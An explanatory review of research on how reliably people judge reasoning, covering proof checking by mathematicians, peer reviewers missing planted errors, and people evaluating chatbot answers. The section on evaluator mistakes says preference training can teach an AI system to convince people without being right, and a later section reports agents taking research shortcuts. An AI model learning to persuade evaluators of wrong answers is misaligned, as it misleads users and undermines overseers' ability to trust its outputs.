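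People also need to know enough to check the argument. Most can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem or the one about Paul, Linda and Patrick, but problems about base rates are harder. Stanovich and West found in 1999 that arguments for the textbook answer to such problems were no more convincing than arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues reply that untrained people can't be expected to discover Bayes' theorem, and that experts have argued about some of these problems.

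People can have the knowledge to follow a correct calculation and still find the wrong answer convincing. The Monty Hall problem needs only simple arithmetic, and the stamp problem needs only addition and subtraction, yet people strongly resisted the correct answers to both. To persuade someone, it may also be necessary to show them where their own reasoning fails. For the Monty Hall problem, that means explaining that the host's choice depends on where the car is, so the two remaining doors are not equally likely to hide it.

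A conversation makes this easier because listeners can raise objections and the speaker can answer them. In their 1986 account, which Trouche and colleagues adopt, Laughlin and Ellis count an answer as demonstrable only if the listeners know enough to recognize a correct solution and the person who has it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Readers of a printed argument can't get a reply to an objection its author did not foresee. This may be why a single argument convinced fewer than half of its readers, while right answers prevailed in nearly all the groups that discussed the same kind of problem. But the groups also had to agree, so some members may have given in without being convinced.

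## Do experts judge reasoning in their own field reliably?

In studies, professional mathematicians rarely accept a short proof that contains a clear mistake, but they agree less about whether a poorly explained proof is good enough. Medical reviewers do much worse at finding errors. In two experiments, they commented on only a quarter to a third of the serious flaws that researchers had planted in papers.

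Mathematics is the clearest test of expert judgement, because a proof is supposed to establish its theorem by reasoning alone. Computers can check proofs written in a formal language, but people usually read and write proofs in ordinary prose, which leaves out many small steps.

### Four short arguments

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight students of mathematics or mathematics teaching who were a few weeks into a university course on proofs. Each judged four arguments that earlier students had written for the theorem that if the square of a positive whole number n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3.

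One argument works. It starts with a number that isn't a multiple of 3, which must have the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The squares are

(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1

(3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

Both are one more than a multiple of 3. So if n is not a multiple of 3, n² isn't either, which proves the theorem.

The other three arguments fail. One contains several algebra mistakes and never properly shows that n is a multiple of 3. Another starts from the assumption that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is too, which proves the converse of the theorem. The shortest goes directly from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that n is a multiple of 3. That conclusion is true, but the argument doesn't justify the step. The same step would fail for 4, since 6 × 6 is a multiple of 4 but 6 is not.

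The students thought aloud and could at first say they were unsure, but they later reread all four arguments and had to decide. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave the same arguments to eight research mathematicians. The table shows how many people in each group agreed with Selden and Selden's verdict.

| Argument | Verdict | Students, first reading | Students, end | Mathematicians |
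|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra mistakes | Invalid | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Two cases | Valid | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Missing step | Invalid | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Converse | Invalid | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On first reading, the students gave 15 right verdicts and 8 wrong ones, and were unsure 9 times. Selden and Selden say the students would probably have done about as well by chance, which is a little harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite verdicts were right. By the end, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right, but the students would have got 24 right by rejecting everything.

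The students often relied on a feeling of understanding. One accepted the argument for the converse and wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand". Another spent 15 minutes on the argument with the algebra mistakes before wrongly accepting it. Most looked for errors in individual lines and seldom asked whether the argument as a whole proved the right statement. Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves pointed out that one argument proved the converse.

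When Selden and Selden asked the students how they read proofs, they said they went step by step and made sure that everything followed. This suggests that they may have overestimated their ability to check proofs, but nobody asked them to rate their confidence, and their nine "unsure" answers show that they also had doubts.

People can correctly reject an argument without finding the mistake in it. Weber describes a 2005 study in which he and Alcock gave 13 mathematics students a flawed proof from real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of those six had a legitimate mathematical reason.

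### What the mathematicians accepted and rejected

Weber's mathematicians worked in fields such as topology, algebra and applied mathematics. None specialized in the subject of the proofs, number theory, which is the study of whole numbers.

One of them rejected the valid argument because its opening lines were awkward. Most of the other disagreement was about the argument with the missing step. All eight knew the theorem that fills the gap, that if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. But they didn't know whether the student who wrote the argument was allowed to assume it. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said the answer depended on what the class had already proved. Counting the last three answers as errors of logic would be misleading.

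Weber then showed the mathematicians up to four harder arguments, presented as something a colleague might submit to a journal. He had deliberately made one of them invalid. It is meant to prove that infinitely many prime numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that there are only finitely many such primes.
2. Multiply them all together and add 4. The result also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
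3. None of the primes on the list divides this new number.
4. But every number that leaves remainder 1 must be divisible by a prime that leaves remainder 1.
5. This is a contradiction, so there must be infinitely many such primes.

The fourth step is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3.

All eight mathematicians rejected this argument, even though its conclusion is true. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) reports a later experiment in which 12 other mathematicians all rejected it too, but only 55% of the 18 first-year students did.

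That is an impressive record, but for only one mistake. Even if each mathematician had a 14% chance of missing it, all 20 would still catch it about 5% of the time. A subtler mistake in a longer proof could be much easier to miss.

Some of Weber's mathematicians also withheld judgement. Four accepted a valid proof about perfect numbers (numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors), but three could not decide and one called it "probably valid".

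The mathematicians in Weber's study did not verify every step rigorously. Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a claim that needed checking. The mathematicians accepted 122 of these claims immediately and another 77 after some thought. In 19 of those 77 cases they relied only on examples, and in two of the 19 they checked a single example. Weber did not ask how certain they were, so they may have regarded some of these claims as very likely rather than proved.

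### Where experts look

Inglis and Alcock used cameras built into a computer screen to track where participants looked as they read Selden and Selden's four arguments, the one about primes, and one from calculus. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but they spent that time differently.

The students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often (79 times per proof, compared with 53), mostly between neighboring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

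To test this idea, the researchers counted how often people looked at a line of the argument about primes, went back to the line before it and then returned. The mathematicians did this about 15 more times where the later line needed a reason than where it did not, compared with a difference of 5 for the students. However, six of the eight pairs of neighboring lines needed a reason, so people who looked back more often everywhere would also show a larger difference.

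The eye movements also cast doubt on mathematicians' descriptions of how they check proofs. Several of Weber's participants said they first read through a proof to get the general idea and then went back for the details. But Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time. One said she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed no such scan. The proofs were short, and mathematicians may read long ones differently. Still, experts can apparently judge an argument well without knowing how they do it.

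### When mathematicians disagree

The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study agreed much less about arguments without a clear mistake. Five of the 12 rejected the valid argument about multiples of 3, and the group split evenly over the calculus argument.

Some objected to the presentation, including one who said that the valid argument had most of the ingredients of a proof, but not in the right order. Others had mathematical concerns. One mathematician said it was unclear which definitions of logarithms and the exponential function the author of the calculus argument was using. Textbooks define these functions in different ways, and a step that needs a proof under one definition may be true automatically under another.

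A larger study confirmed that mathematicians can disagree about a short proof. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about one argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

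This study did measure confidence, and the mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This may be because a single flaw is enough to reject a proof, while accepting it requires trusting every step.

The ratings don't show which side was overconfident, because there was no agreed right answer. If the argument has only one correct verdict, people who were certain of the other verdict were overprecise. But the two sides may have been answering different questions, such as whether the argument could be made rigorous and whether it was already rigorous enough. In the card task, too, people may understand the question differently from the researcher.

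Mathematicians seem to know that their standards differ in unusual cases. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted one that consisted only of a picture. More than 98% agreed on the other three arguments, accepting two typical textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples.

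The mathematicians knew that many colleagues might judge the two unusual proofs differently, so disagreement among experts may not always involve overconfidence. They agreed almost completely on the other three arguments, but this is little evidence of how well mathematicians find mistakes, because none of those arguments was a conventional proof with a hidden flaw.

### Planted errors in medical papers

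Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, its editors usually ask other researchers in the field to review it. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, tested how many errors such reviewers notice. They took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average.

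*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) analyzes a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

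After the first paper, a random third of the reviewers attended a training session, another third received a self-teaching package, and the rest had no training. In the second paper, both trained groups found about three major errors, while the untrained group found about two. The trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors, and Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training has only a slight effect.

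These figures may understate what reviewers notice, because someone who has found one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the others. But this can't explain all the omissions. One of the planted errors was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can make a treatment look better than it is. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to leave out a serious problem, yet fewer than 40% of them mentioned this error, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

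Neither experiment measured whether reviewers believed they had found every error, so the results show that reviewers missed errors but not that they were overconfident. A reviewer who reports two of eight errors may suspect that there are more.

### Corrections to a mathematics benchmark

Errors can also survive review by mathematicians. The research organization Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems for testing AI systems. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

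This figure leaves out errors that reviewers caught before publication, so it does not measure the proportion they miss. A faulty problem can also have an ambiguous question rather than a wrong solution. But the case shows that the good results with short proofs may not carry over to difficult new mathematics. It does not show how confident the reviewers were, or whether they lacked skill or time or trusted the authors too much.

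### Skill, time and trust

Lack of skill best explains why students judge arguments less reliably than mathematicians. In Inglis and Alcock's study, the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the same arguments, but the mathematicians rejected clearly flawed ones much more reliably. The arguments came without their authors' names, so trust in particular authors is unlikely to explain the difference.

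Selden and Selden's students, however, sometimes had the necessary knowledge but did not use it at first. One thought that the converse argument was a proof. After some questions from the interviewer and 30 seconds of silent concentration, she changed her mind and explained what was wrong. Over the interview, she went from one right verdict to four. The extra time may have helped, but so may the questions, because the interviewer was also her teacher and explained some general rules about proofs.

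The evidence on time is weaker for experts. Weber gave the mathematicians at most 45 minutes for the harder arguments, and most did not get through all four. The one who called the proof about perfect numbers "probably valid" said he needed more time to confirm it. Medical reviewers may also miss errors because they are in a hurry, but neither peer-review experiment varied how much time reviewers had. The small effect of training is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may already have known what to look for, or the course may have been too short to teach them.

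Godlee and colleagues tested whether knowing who the authors were made reviewers more trusting. They removed the authors' names and affiliations from some copies of the paper, but the reviewers who received those copies did not find significantly more weaknesses. Those reviewers were also less likely to recommend rejection. If famous names had made the other reviewers lenient, one would expect the opposite. Reviewers may still assume that a paper describes competent and honest work, whoever wrote it.

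In interviews, Weber's mathematicians said trust does affect them. Six of the eight said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they were more inclined to assume a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it. With a colleague's proof, some would work harder to see why the step might be right. This can prevent false rejections, since experienced authors often leave out steps they could easily supply. It can also lead to false acceptances if the reader supplies a justification that doesn't work.

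Trust can also lead experts to skip checking a proof. One of the mathematicians said that he usually doesn't read the proofs in research papers, because if he is convinced that a result is true, "I can just believe it". Participants in the experiments were asked to look for mistakes, so experts probably notice fewer errors when they read for other purposes.

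## How well do people judge the reasoning of AI systems?

People who use AI systems to solve reasoning problems accept many wrong answers and are almost as confident in those as in the right ones. In one experiment, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. Specialists did better in at least one small test, where researchers rejected two AI-written papers on questions they had studied for months.

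### What an evaluator's mistakes do

To train AI systems on human judgments, developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the system to produce more answers like the preferred one. An overconfident evaluator chooses the more convincing answer without checking it, even if it is wrong. There is evidence that this training can make people accept wrong answers more often, because a system can learn to convince people without being right.

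Researchers also ask people to grade an AI system's answers to measure how good it is. An overconfident grader will give credit for wrong answers, especially if she has no answer key or the key contains errors, as some expert-written test problems do. This makes the system look better than it is. Other people have to decide whether to use what an AI system has produced, such as a computer program or a legal argument. If they are too sure it is right, they stop checking and the mistakes remain.

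The damage depends on both the evaluator and how often the system is right. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers and 80% are right. Two evaluators each accept 90% of the right answers, but one accepts 50% of the wrong answers and the other accepts 80%.

| | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 200 | 100 | 160 |
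| All answers accepted | 820 | 880 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 12% | 18% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result for the first evaluator: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.12. Without any evaluator, 20% of the answers would be wrong, so the second evaluator hardly helps. She also rejects 80 right answers to catch 40 wrong ones.

If these evaluators were grading a test, the first would report that the system got 82% right and the second 88%. The true score is 80%. The first evaluator comes close only because the wrong answers she accepts nearly offset the right answers she rejects.

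These numbers measure errors, not overconfidence. About 88% of the answers that the first evaluator accepts are right, so she is well calibrated if she is, on average, 88% sure of them. If she is certain of all of them, she is overprecise by 12 percentage points.

A better system makes accepted answers more reliable even if the evaluator doesn't improve. If 95% of the answers are right, only about 3% of those the first evaluator accepts are wrong. But she now rejects 95 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so about four out of five of her rejections are mistaken.

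### Solving logic problems with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge answers they reached with an AI system's help. Participants answered the 20 law-school admission questions from the logic study by Jansen and colleagues, each shown beside a chat window connected to ChatGPT-4o. They had to send at least one message about each question before answering it. They rated their confidence after every answer and estimated their total score at the end.

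In a second study, the researchers also tested a group without ChatGPT and offered everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

| Group | People | Questions right | Believed right | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without ChatGPT | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, ChatGPT clearly improved people's scores, but the groups with and without it overestimated their scores by about the same amount. ChatGPT had seemed to make people more overconfident in the first study because its users were compared with Jansen and colleagues' participants, who worked alone and overestimated their scores by only 1.4 points. Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than the second study's figures support.

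However, the same overestimation can be a larger mistake when people make fewer errors, because it misses a larger share of them. In the second study, people with ChatGPT got 6.7 questions wrong on average, but their estimated scores implied 2.9 errors, or 43% of the true number. People without it got 10.3 wrong, and their estimates implied 6.4, or 62%.

People overrated ChatGPT as well as themselves. After the first study, they estimated on average that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 questions, but it averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it 100 times. (A few people must have given impossible estimates above 20, but the average was similar in groups where nobody seems to have done so.) Participants may therefore have overestimated their own scores mainly because they overrated ChatGPT's answers.

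On average, people in both studies did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, so their checking removed no more errors than it introduced. In the first study, 136 people scored above ChatGPT's average of 13.65, but 59 of them got 14 right, a score they could easily have reached by copying its answers.

Many people seem to have copied from ChatGPT. In the first study, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the questions and accepting its answers. Aalto University reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per question. The average in the first study was about 2.4, so a minority must have sent many more.

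Confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's confidence averaged 82.5 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated that, given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a person would be more confident in the right one 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

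People who said they understood the technology better overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of .21) but did not score higher. Their knowledge seems to have made them more confident without helping them check the answers.

Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared in the first study. The lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7, but in their statistical model, a bias that everybody shared accounted for this difference. The result is hard to interpret because ChatGPT produced many of the answers, so ranking people by their scores no longer ranks them by how well they reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on the research, similarly argues that a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of the work reveals little about the person's own skill.

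These numbers would be different today. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a newer language model (the type of system behind ChatGPT) answered every question correctly on an official law-school admission test. Someone who copied such a model's answers and guessed that 17 of 20 were right would underestimate her score, though she might still be no better at recognizing a wrong answer.

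### Following wrong advice

Fernandes and colleagues could not control which questions ChatGPT got wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled a chatbot's errors by giving it hidden instructions that made it answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants solved problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Those with access to the chatbot could consult it or ignore it.

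In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the problems right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. Among people who opened the chat, more than 90% followed its advice when it was right and about 80% followed it when it was wrong.

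These rates are close to the second evaluator's in the invented example, but they don't measure quite the same thing. People chose whether to open the chat, and those who did may have been less sure of the answer. Some of those who followed wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, since people without the chatbot missed more than half of the problems. But the fall from 46% to 31% shows that wrong advice also led people away from right answers.

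Shaw and Nave found that using a chatbot made people more confident, even when their answers were wrong. They call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more, and less common among people who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a test of reasoning ability.

In a later experiment, researchers paid people for right answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. This improved performance, but wrong advice from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. Lack of motivation therefore can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice.

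### Long explanations and confident wording

AI systems usually explain their answers, which should give people something to check. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 122 people questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

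The researchers compared these ratings with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer and measured the probability it gave to "true" rather than "false".

The last two columns of the table show how often confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Guessing would again give 50%.

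| Questions | Model | Answers that were right | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| Multiple choice | PaLM 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Trivia | GPT-4o mini | 63% | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach the people reading the explanations. People also generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers to the multiple-choice questions.

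That overconfidence is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models made more mistakes than usual. Someone who reasonably expected a model to perform as it normally does would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

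In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident or the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, which is not a reliable difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the stated confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

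When the researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's ratings were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one.

Most participants had no better answer than the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%.

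These questions tested knowledge more than logic, and the models are now old. A careful reader may spot a faulty inference in an explanation, but can't check an unfamiliar historical date that way. The effect of length may therefore be weaker when people judge an argument.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied evaluators who rated answers from several chatbots over three rounds of tasks. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. They relied more on how an answer looked as the tasks became more demanding. Wrong answers could pass as credible if they were fluent and well organized and had plausible references.

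This study is weaker evidence than the experiment on length. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms from round to round, so they can't say which change made the evaluators rely more on appearance. They also didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, which would have measured the effect of fluency directly.

### Who seems to have written the argument

People's beliefs about who wrote an argument can also affect how they judge it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should keep to the tradition.

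The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. Four groups saw a label saying how the comments had been written, and the fifth saw none. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from AI. The table shows the average ratings of the fallacious comments on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher rating means the comment seemed more logical.

| Label | Rating of fallacious comments |
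|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The label made no clear difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84. But the gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points with no label and only about 0.5 with a human label. So people who thought a human had done most of the work were worse at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones, rather than just more generous to every comment.

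Participants in the two groups with mainly human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully. Yet all the labelled groups were about equally confident in their ratings, including those that judged the fallacies less accurately. Across all participants, confidence averaged 3.86 out of 5 for fallacious comments and 3.90 for sound ones. These ratings can't show how overconfident anyone was, because 3.86 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

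An AI label produced about the same ratings as no label, so the results do not suggest that people are especially gullible about text they know comes from an AI system. People made the most mistakes when they believed that a human was responsible for the text, so they may judge an invalid argument from an AI system less critically if somebody presents it as their own.

The experiment used short comments, half of them fallacious, which is probably a higher proportion than people see in everyday reading. Identifying fallacies also takes some interpretation, and even expert annotators often disagree about the comments in this collection. But that disagreement can't explain the effect of the labels, because all the groups judged the same comments.

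### Two papers that experts rejected

The people in these experiments were mostly not experts in what they judged. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had specialists evaluate much more substantial work. They gave the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI each to an AI agent, a system that can carry out a long task by itself. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, and computing power for experiments. They could not see the original papers.

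One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One paper received a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers rated their confidence in these scores at 4 and 5 out of 5.

One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded from a few failed methods that no method of that kind could work, which he called "a huge leap". The other said the experiments were hard to understand and seemed to result from choices made after the fact. The agents had carried out hundreds of experiments and fixed most of their own technical problems, but this didn't persuade the reviewers that the conclusions followed.

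These reviewers had unusual advantages. They had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which methods were promising and what a convincing answer would need. The papers were also badly written, and one reviewer complained that the writing obscured "what was actually done and found". Both the style and the reasoning therefore counted against the papers, and the reviewers did not have to resist a well-written but mistaken argument.

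The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have released much of the material so that others can check the verdicts.

Even if both rejections were right, two papers provide little evidence of how often such experts would accept bad work, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. To measure false acceptance and false rejection, researchers would need to have experts judge many papers, some sound and some subtly flawed, without telling them which were which.

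### What carries over from experiments on people

People probably make some of the same errors with AI arguments as with human ones. Belief bias depends on whether the conclusion is believable, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear when an AI system wrote the argument. Quick answers tend to feel right, and an AI system can supply one within seconds. However, none of these studies directly tested either effect with AI answers.

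People may judge a chatbot's reasoning less well than they judged arguments in some experiments. In studies by Trouche and colleagues, people who had already found the right answer almost never gave it up after reading a bad argument. But people often consult a chatbot before they have an answer of their own, so nothing alerts them when the chatbot is wrong. This may be one reason wrong advice lowered accuracy in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

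Experience with human mistakes may also mislead people. Someone who has solved the bat-and-ball problem knows which wrong answer tempts other people, but she has no similar experience with the mistakes of AI systems, which may fail on a step that she finds easy.

Nahar and colleagues found some evidence of this difference when they had three language models rate the same comments. People gave relatively high ratings to generalizations from too few cases, while the models did so for arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional. Evaluators who look hardest for the mistakes they would make themselves could miss some of the models' mistakes.

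Experts can also be wrong about where an AI system will fail. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Ten of them correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and the agents resolved all but one. An evaluator with that expectation might spend her time checking the code and overlook a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results.

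Clues about how carefully a person has thought are less useful for judging AI systems. In Mata and Almeida's experiments, good reasoners expected more mistakes from people who had answered hastily. But an AI system can produce a long, orderly explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Mathematicians who give a respected colleague the benefit of the doubt rely on that colleague's record, and a polished style is weak evidence that an AI system has a similar record.

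The most important difference is that many people now judge AI answers to problems they could not solve themselves. By the dual-burden argument, they may also be unable to check those answers, in which case their disagreement with the system is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

Suppose an AI system gets 95% of a set of five-option questions right, and an evaluator can solve half of them. She accepts an answer only if it matches her own. For simplicity, assume her mistakes are unrelated to the system's and spread evenly over the wrong options.

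1. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 are right. She also finds the right answer to half of these questions, so she accepts 475 and rejects 475.
2. The other 50 answers are wrong. She gets half of these questions wrong too, and picks the same wrong option as the system a quarter of the time, so she accepts about 6 and rejects about 44.
3. She therefore rejects about 519 answers, of which 475, or 92%, are right.

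Almost none of the answers she accepts are wrong, but she has rejected half of the system's right answers. If she has no other way to check the reasoning and can tolerate a 5% error rate, accepting every answer may be more sensible. Some researchers hope to give people like her a better check by having AI systems debate each other or write proofs that a computer can verify.

Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated if she is 95% sure of each one. She becomes overconfident if the system's explanations make her surer without helping her find the errors, as longer explanations did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

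## What makes human judgements of reasoning more reliable?

People judge reasoning more reliably when they have learned the rule a problem depends on, or when someone points out a specific mistake that they can check. Feedback and counterarguments mostly lower people's confidence, which reduces overconfidence but doesn't help them identify which of their answers are wrong. A majority vote can make judgements worse when a problem has a tempting wrong answer, because most voters may choose it.

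### Teaching the rule

In Kruger and Dunning's card study, a ten-minute training packet on the exact method the problems required removed most of the low scorers' overestimation. General teaching can do much less. In *Pragmatic Versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*, Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986) gave students card problems before and after a semester-long introductory logic course, which hardly improved their choices. A student can learn that "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, and still not see how to use this to choose which cards to turn.

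The effects of training about particular biases seem to last longer than one might expect. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about several biases, including the bias blind spot and the habit of judging probability by resemblance. The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced each bias by at least about 19% at both times. Much of the bias remained, and the tests covered the same biases as the training.

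Teaching works best when the likely mistake is known in advance. A teacher can warn students not to confuse a theorem with its converse, but nobody can prepare a reviewer for every way a medical study might go wrong. That may be why trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors planted in papers.

### Feedback on confidence

Calibration feedback changes people's confidence rather than their skill. A person answers many questions and estimates the probability that each answer is right. She then learns, for example, that only 70% of the answers she gave with 90% confidence were correct.

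Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people this kind of feedback over 11 sessions of 200 judgements each. People became considerably better calibrated, with almost all of the improvement coming from the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

This kind of feedback can leave resolution unchanged, because a person can fix her calibration by lowering all her confidence ratings by the same amount, as Ana could. She then knows roughly how many of her answers are wrong, but not which ones. This is still useful to an evaluator who can get a second opinion on doubtful cases.

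The same correction can also make people's estimates less accurate on another test. Mata's students in Heidelberg overestimated their scores on the CRT but underestimated them on a general-knowledge quiz. Had the CRT taught them to lower all their estimates, their quiz estimates would have been even further off.

### Considering the opposite

People can also look for reasons they might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose between two answers to a question, write down a reason, and then say how likely they were to be right. Writing a reason against the chosen answer made people's confidence more accurate, but writing a reason for it did not, presumably because people already had such reasons in mind.

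Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) used a similar method in *Considering the Opposite*, where people with strong views on capital punishment evaluated studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. They became less biased when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

Fisher and Keil's results, however, suggest that arguing for the opposing side helps only partly. When people did this, strong feelings about the topic inflated their first ratings of their arguments less, but they still overrated those arguments.

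With a syllogism, considering the opposite means looking for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Replacing whales with lizards in the syllogism about mammals gives such a case. Someone who only asks whether whales might not be mammals will miss the flaw, because the conclusion is true.

Looking for reasons to doubt an answer fails when none come to mind. A person who is sure that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem may look for a reason to doubt it, find none, and become surer. Asking for many reasons can also make people surer. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways an event could have turned out differently. People asked for ten ways showed more hindsight bias than people asked for two, probably because they found the longer list hard to complete and took the difficulty as evidence that other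 outcomes were unlikely.

### Majority votes

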